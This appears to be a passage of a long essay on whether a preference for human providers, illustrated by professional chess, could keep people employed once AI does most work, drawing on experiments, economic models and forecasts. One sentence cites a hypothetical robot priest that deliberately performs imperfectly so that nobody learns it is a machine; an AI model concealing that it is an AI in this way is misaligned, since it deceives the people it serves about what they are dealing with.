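None of this compares humans with machines. Imas makes that comparison in his essay *What will be scarce?*, which reports an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel. People bid for physical art prints that differed in how much AI had contributed. Being the only copy instead of one of many raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent and that of an AI-generated print by 21 per cent. Imas's explanation is that people regard anything made with AI as reproducible, whatever the seller says about the number of copies.

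If a human print and an AI print would each sell for $10 as one of many copies, the human print would sell for $14.40 as the only copy and the AI print for $12.10, a premium of 19 per cent for the human print. The $10 price is an assumption, because the essay does not give the bids. It also gives no sample size or margin of error, so the result deserves less weight than those of Abel and Johnson or Conlon and Schwardmann, who published their designs in detail.

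Exclusivity may explain why these experiments disagree. A computer game or short story can be copied without limit, so its buyers don't expect to be the only owner, but the buyer of a single print might. If this explanation is right, the premium for human work should be largest for originals and performances, and smallest for anything people consume as a file.

Exclusivity is also a limited source of work, because it depends on turning customers away. Imas and Madarász asked 100 people what they would pay for an art print if all of them could buy it, and what they would pay if only 60 could. The median was 50 per cent higher with exclusion. Imas describes it as nearly doubling, which fits the T-shirts better. If every remaining buyer paid 50 per cent more and 40 per cent of buyers were turned away, sales revenue would be

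1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

of what it was before. The seller would come out ahead only by saving the cost of the prints that were not made. Imas and Madarász find that exclusion is worthwhile in their data if each print costs at least $2 to make. For an artist, part of that cost is the artist's own labour, so the seller gains by using less of it.

Imas extends the argument from art to teachers, nurses, therapists and other workers whose attention is part of what the customer buys, and he forecasts that this sector will grow. An hour of a therapist's time is exclusive, like a unique print, but a patient may want it for what happens in the session, whether or not anyone else can have it. The experiments with prints and T-shirts cannot separate those motives.

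### Evidence from real marketplaces

Buyers in ordinary markets spend more than participants in experiments and choose for their own purposes. But human and AI products also differ in quality and price, so it is hard to tell how much buyers pay for human involvement itself.

Stanford's business school describes research on an online image marketplace that began to accept labelled AI pictures. The data covered more than 3.2 million images and 62,000 artists and other producers. Samuel Goldberg, one of the researchers, says that buyers treat AI images as substitutes for human ones. Typical buyers are bloggers who need an illustration or firms that need a picture for a pamphlet, and the artist's identity matters little to them. Goldberg calls the possibility that AI will push humans out of such markets "a real policy concern".

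Buyers in one app marketplace appeared less keen on AI-made apps, according to a study reported by Fortune (2026). Zhang, a researcher Fortune interviewed, offered two explanations. Apps that people made with heavy AI assistance may be worse, because the new tools let inexperienced developers into the market. When AI alone had obviously made an app, buyers may have valued it less because it lacked scarcity and a human contribution. Only the second explanation involves a preference for humans, and we cannot tell from sales figures alone how much of the difference it explains.

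### Watching people compete

None of these buyers was paying to watch a contest, which would be the closest case to professional chess. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on what spectators would pay to watch people compete instead of machines.

Researchers have studied related questions. *Turing Tests in Chess* (2024) tested whether 24 chess players, each playing eight fast games, could tell a human opponent from a computer. *Game AI Not Fun?* (2026) brought together experiments that compared people who believed they were playing a human with people who knew they were playing a computer. Those experiments measured how much the players enjoyed the game, but someone can enjoy playing a computer without wanting to watch two computers play. Enjoyment, like a rating, also doesn't show how much someone would pay.

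Marginal Revolution's *Observations on computer chess spectatorship* (2010) noted that few people enjoyed watching engines play each other, although the chess was much better. It also observed that people enjoyed live human games more when a computer judged the moves for them, and broadcasters acted on this a few years later with the evaluation bar. The post suggested that engine games have little suspense and that spectators often cannot tell where the losing engine went wrong. Both problems are with the chess itself, so a more entertaining engine might avoid them.

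There are good reasons to expect people to care more about human involvement in a contest than in a product they buy. People can enjoy a falling-blocks game without thinking about its designer, but the sociologist Anicker argues that chess spectators care about the moves because the players do. This would explain why buyers can be indifferent to who designed a game while chess audiences care who is playing. But this argument rests only on plausibility, and the designers in Conlon and Schwardmann's study also found it plausible that buyers would prefer their games to the AI's.

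An experiment could settle much of this with existing methods. The experimenters would mix grandmasters' games with games between engines that blunder as often, and keep only the games that viewers cannot tell apart. They would show each viewer most of a game, then offer the last ten minutes at a random price. Only some viewers would know whether the players were human. If only those viewers paid more for the human games, the premium would reflect a preference for human players, not a difference in the chess.

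The experiment should also vary whether viewers know the players' names and life stories, because Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that familiarity could create a preference for humans that their buyers did not show. The results would show whether viewers would pay extra to watch any human, including an unknown grandmaster, or only Carlsen and a few other players they had heard of.

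## Economic models of work when people prefer human providers

Experiments can show whether people will pay extra for a human provider, but not how much of their income they would spend on human providers if machines made almost everything else. That share depends on what people buy as they get richer, which several economists have modeled. Most of them expect some human work to remain, but they disagree about how much of national income it would earn.

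### From cheap goods to human services

Alex Imas, a professor at the University of Chicago and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, makes the most detailed optimistic argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means machines that can do all economically useful work.) In *What will be scarce?*, he supposes that machines can produce most goods at very low cost. Prices fall, and real incomes rise because the same pay buys more.

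As people's incomes grow, they spend a larger share on some goods and a smaller share on others. Income elasticity measures how fast spending on a good grows as income grows, and an elasticity of 1 means they grow at the same rate. Suppose a household spends 20 per cent of its income on a good with an elasticity of 1.5. If its income doubles, its spending on that good rises by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, and the good's share of income rises to about 28 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the share would fall to about 14 per cent.

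Imas expects spending and jobs to move towards what he calls the relational sector as automated goods get cheaper. This sector covers goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them, such as teaching and therapy. People can have enough food or shirts, he argues, but the desire for exclusive things that his experiments measured is much harder to satisfy. Human services will also become relatively expensive, because a therapist cannot see ten times as many patients a day. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease and usually treat it as a problem, but Imas welcomes it because the higher prices pay people's wages.

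Imas's main precedent is farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2 per cent now, although farms produce far more. He relies on a 2021 study in which Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri attributed over 75 per cent of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and only about a quarter to changes in relative prices. This is good evidence that people want different things as they get richer. It is weaker evidence that they want human providers, because until recently almost every service needed people to provide it, so growing demand for banking, for example, did not show that customers preferred human clerks.

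Imas also looks at what rich households buy now. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. But this may not show a preference for human providers, since parents may be paying for the degree and diners for the food. Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch, raised a deeper objection in a comment on the essay. He argued that the spending of someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England would have been a poor guide to how an American spends $40,000 today, because most of what the American buys did not exist then.

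The essay's business example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and ran its shops with fewer staff, then decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded more customers to stay. But seats and ceramic cups don't require baristas, and a company can regret cutting too many staff even if its customers don't value human contact for its own sake.

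According to Imas, education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans, about 30% of the labour force. That total presumably includes many cleaners and administrators whom customers never meet, so it overstates how many jobs depend on a preference for human providers.

Imas forecasts that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of rich economies, but he says workers' share of national income may well shrink. He is more worried about poor countries that depend on making standard goods for rich countries.

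### How much of national income would go to workers

The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers and not to owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and company shares. It has long been around 60 per cent, although many countries have seen it decline in recent decades. If *h* is the share of spending that goes to human-provided goods, λ the labour share in that sector and μ the labour share in the rest of the economy, then

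labour share = *h*λ + (1 − *h*)μ

Even in the human sector λ is below 1, because a therapist has to rent a room. The table uses invented numbers.

| | *h* | λ | μ | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Machines take over the other sector | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.156 |
| Spending also moves to human providers | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.428 |

Tripling the share of spending on human providers recovers almost two-thirds of what workers lost. People would have to spend 82 per cent of their money on human-provided goods to bring the labour share back to 0.58.

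Workers' total income can rise even as their share of output falls, if output grows enough. If output grows tenfold while the labour share falls from 0.58 to 0.156, workers' total income grows by a factor of 2.7, from 0.58 to 1.56 times the old output. If output grew by less than a factor of 3.7, workers would earn less in total than before.

The calculation also covers only total pay, so a few stars could earn most of it while other workers earned less than they do now. Workers whose pay did rise 2.7-fold could afford far more machine-made goods, but not 2.7 times as much of everything. If a nurse's pay and a teacher's pay both nearly tripled, the nurse could buy no more hours of the teacher's time than before.

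### New things to buy

The formula leaves open whether *h* would rise. Trammell set out his own view in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), which begins by showing how even a mild taste for human services could keep the labour share high. In one version of his model, a person who has *K* units of machine-made goods and *L* units of human services gets satisfaction of

*N*(1 − e^(−*K*/*N*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

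Here *N* is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can give, and the maximum for human services is 1. Prices depend on how much satisfaction one more unit adds, which is e^(−*K*/*N*) for machine-made goods and e^(−*L*) for human services. Spending on each is its price times its quantity. The table assumes that each person gets one unit of human services, and that workers receive all the spending on those services and none of the spending on machine-made goods.

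| Machine-made goods, *K* | Ceiling, *N* | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 100 | 1% |

If machines produce ten times as much of the same goods, people get nearly all the benefit those goods can offer. One more unit is almost worthless to them, so they spend 99 per cent of their income on services provided by humans. But if inventors also create new goods that raise the maximum benefit goods can offer tenfold, people spend only 1 per cent of their income on those services.

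Trammell thinks the ceiling will keep rising, because advanced machines will invent new goods as well as make them. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000, who might have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. Singers' share of spending is still tiny, because people invented new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink likewise fell from over 50 per cent of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20 per cent, as competitors developed new drinks.

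Customers' time is another constraint, because most human services take up hours as well as money and so compete with other things the customer could be doing. Trammell notes that people who prefer a driverless taxi would not switch to a human driver even if the ride were free. Machine-made entertainment could draw people away from live performers in the same way if it were good enough.

He makes a partial exception for stars, conceding that even a colossal effort might not produce entertainment that people prefer to Lionel Messi or Magnus Carlsen. But arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 per cent of American GDP, and the sector's wages less than 0.6 per cent, so human sport and chess could survive in full while the labour share of income fell almost to zero.

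Imas and Trammell discussed their disagreement in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Imas said the right comparison was with jobs such as a doctor's, not with singers and ballerinas. AI might do all of a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis while the patient still paid more to hear the result from a person. Including such jobs makes the potential sector much larger than the performing arts. However, Imas acknowledged that nobody has the data to say which jobs are relational. Researchers would have to ask what customers would pay for a service with one human task left in it, and for the same service with none. Trammell's central prediction was a negligible share for human services, but he said it could go either way.

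Imas better explains why spending has changed in the past, but Trammell has the stronger argument against assuming those changes will continue. Rising incomes moved people from farm work into services at a time when machines could do few of those services. Neither economist has evidence from a period when customers could choose between a person and an equally capable machine for most of what they bought.

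### What would set people's wages

The economist Daniel Susskind argues that even if machines could do every task better than people, people would still have some tasks, for three reasons. Customers might prefer a human, as they do in chess, where they admire achievement by human standards. They might think it morally wrong to leave a decision such as a criminal sentence to a machine. And even where nobody cares who does the work, it might be wasteful to leave people idle, because of comparative advantage.

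Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft 100 contracts or tend ten gardens, and a person can draft one contract or tend one garden. If the person spends the hour gardening, that frees a tenth of an hour of machine time, enough to draft ten contracts. The person could have drafted only one, so by comparative advantage the person should garden.

The same example shows how little the work might pay. The hour of gardening is worth ten contracts, so if machines become so plentiful that ten contracts cost 50 cents, nobody will pay the gardener more than 50 cents an hour. Susskind accepts that comparative advantage guarantees people some task to do, but not that the task will pay a living wage.

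The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who advises Anthropic on economics, built a general model around this ceiling on wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy or advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts and perhaps judging, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it.

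In Restrepo's model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, while some supplementary work stays with people because computing power is more useful elsewhere. No one earns more than the value of the computing power that could replace them. Computing power keeps growing and the number of workers does not, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second and that computers might one day perform 10^54 in total. On those figures, eight billion people would contribute less than one part in 10^26 of the total.

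He also finds that workers' total pay would be higher than before AGI. He argues that a representative group of workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. An efficient economy could not gain from their leaving, so they must earn at least as much by staying. The argument fails if the zone has to compete with machines for land, energy or raw materials. It also compares total pay with that in an economy with no computing power at all, unlike today's.

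In *Discussion*, a reply to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much less certain that workers will gain. They point out that wages have fallen when automation took over the most expert parts of a job. They also worry that owners of AI systems could use their wealth to gain political power and stop paying workers what their work is worth.

Thompson and colleagues also criticise two of Restrepo's assumptions that bear on Imas's argument. The first is that enough computing power can replace any human work. They doubt that this holds for athletes, because sport gets its value from human struggle and achievement. The second is that people divide their spending in the same way however rich they become. As evidence against this, they cite a study co-written by Lashkari, which Imas also relies on. Imas and Restrepo therefore reach different conclusions partly because Imas expects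 new jobs to come from a change in spending that Restrepo's model leaves out.

But Thompson and colleagues also show that an economy could grow without limit even if machines never learned to replace athletes, as long as machines could do enough of the other work. A job that only humans can do need not be scarce or well paid. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, describe an extreme case in which a worker must press the machines' on-switch every morning. Production requires human labour, yet almost nobody has a job that pays enough to live on.

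### Whether people would keep preferring humans

Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people keep because customers want a human, even though a machine would be cheaper and better. Their examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. They argue that such jobs will last only if customers can tell humans from machines, still prefer humans when machines have a better record, and have enough income to pay for human work.

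People may find it hard to tell human providers from machines. Korinek and Juelfs imagine a robot priest that has more emotional intelligence than any human but performs slightly imperfectly so that nobody finds out it is a robot. Chess organisers can check for engine use by filling a player's room with cameras, but a congregation is unlikely to monitor its priest that way.

Customers might also know that they are dealing with a machine and not mind. Restrepo describes an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and combines the skills of the best therapists in the world. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human instead, or deny a sick child better treatment for the sake of human contact. Most parents would surely choose the better treatment. Therapy is less clear, because some patients may want another person to know what they are going through. Susskind distinguishes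 understanding someone's emotions, which machines increasingly do well, from feeling them, which would require a conscious machine. AI can learn to supply the relationship itself if patients are paying to be understood, but it may not be able to if they are paying for someone who feels with them.

Tastes could also change in a generation that grows up confiding in AI. Susskind doubts that people will always prefer a human process no matter how good the machine's results become, and suggests they may even come to admire art because a machine made it. When Patel raised the subject, Imas called it an open question but suggested that evolution favours people who want human company, since they are more likely to find a partner. But tastes can change within a generation, much faster than natural selection works.

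Chess is some evidence that people still prefer human opponents after they get used to machines. Engines were already stronger than any human when people who started playing online in 2020 took up the game, yet those people still mostly play each other. But an engine does not chat, remember a player's troubles or offer sympathy, so chess does not show whether people would give up human company for a machine that did.

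In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Clara Collier accepts that relationships may become the centre of life after AI takes over other work, but she dislikes the prospect. She compares the court of Louis XIV, rich women in an American city in the 1980s, and working-class Italian Americans in 1950s Boston. None of these groups got their status from paid work, and people in each spent much of their time guarding their position or enforcing conformity. She suggests that an economy built on relational jobs could be stifling if those jobs go to people with the right connections. Three case studies cannot establish this, and a salaried nurse or teacher is in a different position from a courtier. Collier also finds that the Bostonians' values shifted as their economic conditions improved, which is a reason to doubt that present tastes will last.

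### Who would buy the human services

If machines do most of the work, most income goes to the people who own them, so demand for human services depends on what the owners buy. Patel described the problem as a leak. Workers who serve one another spend part of their pay on machine-made goods, and that money returns to workers only if the owners spend it on human services.

The labour share formula shows how much this matters. In this example, λ is still 0.7 and μ is still 0.02, and workers own no capital and spend 60 per cent of their income on human-provided goods. Capital owners can spend their income on human-provided goods, machine-made goods or building more machines.

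| Owners' income spent on human-provided goods | Labour share |
|---|---|
| 60% | 43% |
| 20% | 21% |
| None | 3% |

Workers have the same preference for human services in every row. If the owners do not share it, the workers' preference for one another's services supports almost no income.

Very rich people buy a lot of human work, such as private cooking and handmade clothes, but spend little of their wealth on it. Patel's example was Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his fortune in Meta shares, where it pays for data centres. Trammell added that the owners who save the most will own a growing part of the economy, so their tastes will eventually matter most. They may want to explore space, gain political influence or top the rich list, and once machines can build machines, none of these aims will require many workers.

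Imas replied that the return on investment would fall as machines became plentiful, so owners would have less reason to save. He also noted that past tycoons had eventually spent their fortunes, often on things such as libraries that won them admiration. Patel objected that they did so because they were going to die. Imas conceded that his argument would not apply if a few people valued accumulation for its own sake and owned enough of the economy. Taxes could change the result by moving income from owners to people who would spend it on one another, but then human jobs would depend on political decisions as well as customers' preferences.

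### What economists forecast

Surveys of economists suggest less extreme outcomes than the models do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 14 per cent chance to a scenario of rapid progress in which, by 2030, AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

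The economists forecast the labour force participation rate, which is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 per cent in 2025. If AI progress is rapid, their median forecast is 59.1 per cent in 2030 and 55 per cent in 2050. They attributed about half of the fall by 2050 to AI, or around 10 million jobs. They were very uncertain, and their 80 per cent range for 2050 runs from 45.5 to 61 per cent. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* gives 2050 forecasts of 57.0 per cent if progress is moderate and 59.2 per cent if it is slow.

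So even if machines outperform people at most things, the typical economist expects more than half of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050. That is compatible with Imas's view, but the economists may have different reasons, since slow adoption or regulation could also keep people in work. The participation rate also doesn't measure pay, because it includes people who work for very little.

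The economists also forecast modest growth, with output rising by about 3.5 per cent a year in 2050 in the rapid scenario. If output grew at that rate from 2025 to 2050, the economy would become about 2.4 times as large. It would need to become 3.7 times as large to keep workers' total income from falling if their share of income dropped from 0.58 to 0.156. The forecasters presumably do not expect such a large drop, but the comparison shows that workers could lose out if automation spread much faster than the economy grew.

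According to the study's working paper, the experts disagree mainly because they have different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. Better predictions of how fast AI will improve would therefore not settle the argument between Imas and Trammell.

Other economists are just as unsure. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports a May poll that asked whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years. Almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10 per cent agreed. Over half, however, expected AI to reduce the earning potential of substantial numbers of highly skilled workers. Haver Analytics tracked the American labour share up to the first quarter of 2026 and found that the widely expected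 fall due to AI had not yet happened.

The economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect that, if progress is rapid, the richest tenth of Americans will hold 80 per cent of the country's wealth by 2050, a level last reached in 1939. Demand for human providers would then depend heavily on whether that tenth wanted to hire them.

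## How far competitive games resemble other work

Imas and Trammell disagree about future spending on human providers partly because nobody has measured which jobs customers would still want a person to do. Four questions help to show how closely a job resembles a chess champion's:

1. Is the buyer paying for a person's performance or for a result?
2. Can rules keep machines out?
3. Is the buyer a consumer free to indulge a taste, or a firm that rivals can undercut?
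4. How many paid places does the demand support?

A chess champion does well on everything except the number of paid places.

### Performance or result

One argument is that people like some products for who made them and others for their content. Most chess spectators cannot follow a grandmaster game in detail, so they watch for the contest between two people. Novel readers mainly want the story, and many fictional characters are more famous than their authors. A rough test is whether the public can name the best performers. Football fans can name their team's players, but few people know who directed the last Marvel film they saw.

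The test works better for mass entertainment than for personal services. A good nurse is unknown to the public, but her patients may care very much that she is the one who comes. The test also fails for some books, since many readers buy whatever a favourite novelist writes next.

A more basic difference, according to the sceptic who called chess a cherry-picked example, is that games have no consequences outside themselves, while superhuman legal or engineering work would be worth a great deal. The sceptic asked whether millions would watch a streamer play "bullet briefs" with an AI lawyer, and how many lawyers could make a living from streaming.

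Mistakes make chess more entertaining to watch, as when a champion blunders and the evaluation bar swings. In law, a mistake can send a client to prison. Music, fiction and restaurant service are more like chess, because imperfect work there does little harm, and they employ far more people than chess does.

### A firm that rivals can undercut

*Autonomy in chess vs markets* illustrates the problem for firms with data labelling, which means marking up pictures or text so that AI systems can learn from them. Suppose every labelling firm has people supervise its AI, which adds 10 per cent to the cost. One firm then replaces the supervisors with AI and sells equally good data for less. Many buyers may boycott it on principle, but those that buy from it will have lower costs than their competitors and can drive them out of business over time.

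That happens faster when data makes up a larger share of the buyer's costs. Suppose a buyer has revenue of $100 and costs of $95, and supervised data costs 10 per cent more than unsupervised data. If data makes up 30 per cent of the buyer's costs, switching to unsupervised data saves $2.59 and raises profit from $5 to $7.59. If data makes up 1 per cent, switching saves only 9 cents, and the owners could keep paying for human supervision for as long as they liked.

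The example also assumes that buyers can check quality for free. When they cannot, human supervision may be their best evidence that the data is good, and paying for it is sensible even for a firm that doesn't otherwise prefer human work.

Consumers are under less competitive pressure than businesses, so they can choose to pay more for a handmade bowl. *Autonomy in chess vs markets* argues that this probably doesn't help workers far up the supply chain, and cites fast fashion, self-service checkouts and eggs from caged hens. Eggs are a mixed example. Many shoppers pay extra for free-range eggs, and the European Union banned the barren battery cage in 2012, so farmers there cannot use it to undercut one another.

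Professional licences can protect workers in a similar way, but they often reserve only the final approval for a person. A reader of Persuasion quoted their doctor's prediction that "The doctor will specialize in taking responsibility." If so, one doctor might take responsibility for work that used to occupy ten. The rules of chess protect more work because they require the player to choose every move.

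### Superstars

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why a few people in some occupations earn so much more than their colleagues. This requires that audiences see a weaker performer as a poor substitute for a better one, even at a lower price, and that the performer can serve more customers with little extra effort. Chess meets the second condition because Carlsen plays the same game whether a thousand people or a million are watching, whereas even the best plumber can mend only one sink at a time.

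Suppose each of 100 towns has an entertainer with 1,000 fans who each pay $30 a year, so each entertainer earns $30,000. Broadcasting then lets the best entertainer reach all 100,000 fans for $10 each. The star earns $1 million, the fans pay a third as much for a better show, and the other 99 entertainers lose their audiences.

Economists disagree about how much talent matters in becoming a star. *Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) attributes to Rosen the view that stars are more talented than their rivals. Adler argues instead that one of several equally good people can become a star, because fans enjoy a performer more when they can discuss that performer with other fans. If Adler is right, a grandmaster who plays as well as a star may still earn very little.

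In *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (2021), Koenig tested Rosen's theory on the arrival of television in the United States. Early stations had to film most shows live near their antennas, so a new station gave local entertainers an audience about ten times the size of a theatre's. Stations opened at different times in different places, so Koenig could compare places that had a station with places that did not have one yet.

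After a television station opened, the share of local entertainers whose income reached the top 1 per cent of American wages doubled. The share in mid-paid jobs fell, and the number of entertainers' jobs shrank by about 13 per cent. Regulators stopped issuing licences for four years from 1948, and places that were next in line for a station showed no such changes, which is good evidence that television caused them. Audiences' preference for human performers did not protect the entertainers who lost their jobs, because those who gained were human too.

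### How many people live from chess

The available estimates of chess incomes are players' guesses. *Making Money in Chess* suggests that the top 50 players earn over $100,000 a year and that most players near the bottom of the top 100 earn $50,000 to $70,000. *How Much Does a Chess Grandmaster Make?* concludes that only grandmasters rated above 2700, a few dozen people, can live by playing. The best available estimate is probably that about 100 people worldwide can do so, though the true number could be several times higher because a modest income goes further in poor countries.

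Most people who earn a living from chess teach it. One player counts 100 chess professionals in the Netherlands, of whom 98 teach and two live from playing alone. If the same ratio held everywhere, 100 people living from playing alone would imply about 5,000 chess professionals.

The number per million players depends on who counts as a player. *How Many Chess Players Are There In The World?* repeats the claim of 600 million players, which has no sound basis. About 30 million people could account for all the games on Chess.com, and just under 300,000 play in rated tournaments. The last column applies the higher ratio, which includes teachers, to the roughly 1.3 million lawyers in the United States.

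| Who counts as a player | Living from playing, per million | All professionals, per million | Lawyers left at the higher ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million claimed players | 0.2 | 8 | 11 |
| 30 million online players | 3 | 170 | 220 |
| 300,000 tournament players | 330 | 17,000 | 22,000 |

Even in the most generous row, more than 98 per cent of the lawyers would have to find other work. That comparison is artificial because few people would draft contracts as a hobby, but a comparison by population avoids the problem. The Dutch count gives fewer than six chess professionals per million inhabitants. At that rate, the United States would have about 1,900 lawyers. The count seems to leave out streamers, organisers and the staff of chess sites, but tripling it to include them would still give fewer than 6,000 lawyers.

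Performing as a whole supports more people than chess. Koenig's census data show an average of 49 performing entertainers per 100,000 Americans in the middle of the twentieth century. If lawyers were only that common, the country would now have about 167,000 of them, roughly an eighth of today's number.

These ratios show how few people a market can support when customers pay mainly to watch the best. They do not measure jobs that engines destroyed, because chess supported few people before engines too. In an interview that Chess Daily News reproduced, the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan said the United States had no chess professionals when he was playing in the 1970s and 1980s. Another American grandmaster, Ben Finegold, recalled tournaments where he could eat if he won the last round and, if he lost, drove home for three or four hours wondering how to pay the rent.

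### When humans and engines played as a team

Many optimists expect most professionals to keep their jobs by working with AI. The journalist Francisco Toro forecast in Persuasion that lawyers, doctors, engineers and writers would follow elite chess players, who became much stronger by training with engines. But chess players compete without engines, while the lawyers in his forecast would use AI for the work itself. Chess has also tried letting players use engines during games.

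In 1998 Kasparov organised a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which both players could consult a computer during the game. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. He concluded that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament was open to any combination of players and computers. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players using computers, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*. The only engine to reach the quarter-finals without human help then lost badly to a grandmaster with a weaker machine. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that the winners were two American amateurs, rated 1685 and 1398, who used three computers. Kasparov thought they had won by managing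 their machines better than the grandmasters did.

The human advantage soon shrank. Nickel reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that an engine playing alone on 32 processors finished first in the qualifying stage of the sixth event. Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* later compared 850 performances by freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 with about as many by engines alone. Of the 100 performances that agreed most often with a stronger engine from 2013, 85 were by freestyle teams. But the teams' errors were slightly larger on average than the engines'.

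By 2014, human-engine teams had only a small advantage over engines playing alone. Nickel (2014) reports in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that the teams led 53.5–42.5 after 18 rounds, equivalent to an Elo lead of about 40 points. They won 24 games, lost 13 and drew 59, and a split of wins that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. The teams also had White more often, and 20 of their 24 wins came with White. One privately owned engine on powerful hardware tied with them over 30 games.

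Correspondence chess gives people the best chance to add to an engine's play, because players have days to think about each move and may use engines. Draws made up 26 per cent of games in its world championship finals in 1950–53, 54 per cent in 1999–2004 and 93 per cent in 2017–19, according to results listed by CCLA, an American correspondence chess league. Two finals later the share was 87.5 per cent, and one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games.

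The American Jon Edwards won that final and denied that the best computers had simply prevailed. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) said that engines had checked his long-term plans but that the ideas were "human inspired and directed". Yet in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* he admitted that one of his wins came from a clerical error and that strong events now regularly end without a single win. He expects accountants, doctors, lawyers and taxi drivers to face similar pressure within a decade.

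In the following final, the first 55 games to finish were all draws (Jouni, 2023, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*). Nine wins appeared a month later, after the death of one of the players, three-time champion Aleksandr Dronov.

The writer Gwern Branwen calls a machine "ultrahuman" when no person can improve its results, even by working with it. The Algorithmic Bridge dates that point in chess to about 2020, 23 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The exact date is debatable, since Edwards's plans may have helped him as late as 2022. People kept watching human championships after human advice had stopped improving engines' moves, so human play survived because people wanted it, regardless of whether humans could still help an engine.

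It is less clear whether other work will follow the same path. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes Branwen's forecast that no useful partnership between people and machines will last more than ten years. A commenter objected that people can't generalise so easily from games with limited options and no hidden information. Branwen replied that, in that case, Kasparov and others should not have presented human-engine teams as a model for work in general.

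Most experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw. If so, a human partner can add nothing to an engine that never loses. Most other work has no such limit, so people might go on improving a machine's output for longer, but chess offers no evidence that they could do so indefinitely.

### Five occupations

| Occupation | What the buyer wants | Rules that reserve the work | Who pays | What limits paid places |
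|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musician | A performance at concerts, a result in adverts | Almost none | Fans and firms | Stars can reach huge audiences |
| Teacher | Both | Qualifications, in most state schools | Mostly governments | Class sizes and budgets |
| Lawyer | Mostly a result | Licences and court rules | Firms and individuals | Hours needed per case |
| Radiologist | A result | Licences and liability | Hospitals and insurers | Scans ordered and read per hour |
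| Programmer | A result | Almost none | Mostly firms | Demand for software |

Musicians' work most resembles that of chess players. People buy concert tickets to see particular performers, and *Autonomy in chess vs markets* predicts that theatre, live music and sport will survive for the same reason as chess. But a firm that needs thirty seconds of music for an advert rarely cares who wrote it, and many musicians depend on such commissions between concerts. Concerts may not support many more musicians either, since television made a few entertainers rich while reducing the number of entertainment jobs.

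Chess coaching gives some reason to expect that demand for teachers will last. Free engines find better moves than any coach, yet nearly all the Dutch professionals teach. Engines often give the best move without a reason that a twelve-year-old could use, and a weekly lesson makes a child practise. Schools also look after children while their parents work, and governments have no rivals that can undercut them. But coaches may have survived only because engines are bad at explaining, and AI tutors can explain. A government short of money could also double class sizes while keeping the rule that a qualified adult must be in the room.

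Law is a contest, like chess, and in many courts only a licensed person may represent someone else. A defendant who faces prison may want a human advocate however good the machine is. If one side prepares its case with better AI, the other side has to respond, so the total amount of work may not fall. But much legal work consists of contracts and filings for companies that compare prices, and one licensed lawyer could approve what a program drafted. The León match also suggests a risk for the highest-paid lawyers, because clients have less reason to pay extra for the better lawyer if both sides have the same AI.

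Patients rarely meet the radiologist who reads their scan, so Schneier's point about diagnosing tumours applies here. A hospital that banned a more accurate machine, as chess bans engines, would miss some tumours. Radiologists' corrections might also come to make the machine's answers worse on average, as chess players' corrections did. Yet hospitals still train radiologists, ten years after the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training them. Radiologists also carry out procedures and advise other doctors, cheaper readings may lead doctors to order more scans, and someone has to answer for mistakes. These are good reasons to expect the job to last for some time, but none of them is a preference for human work, so the survival of human chess does not strengthen them.

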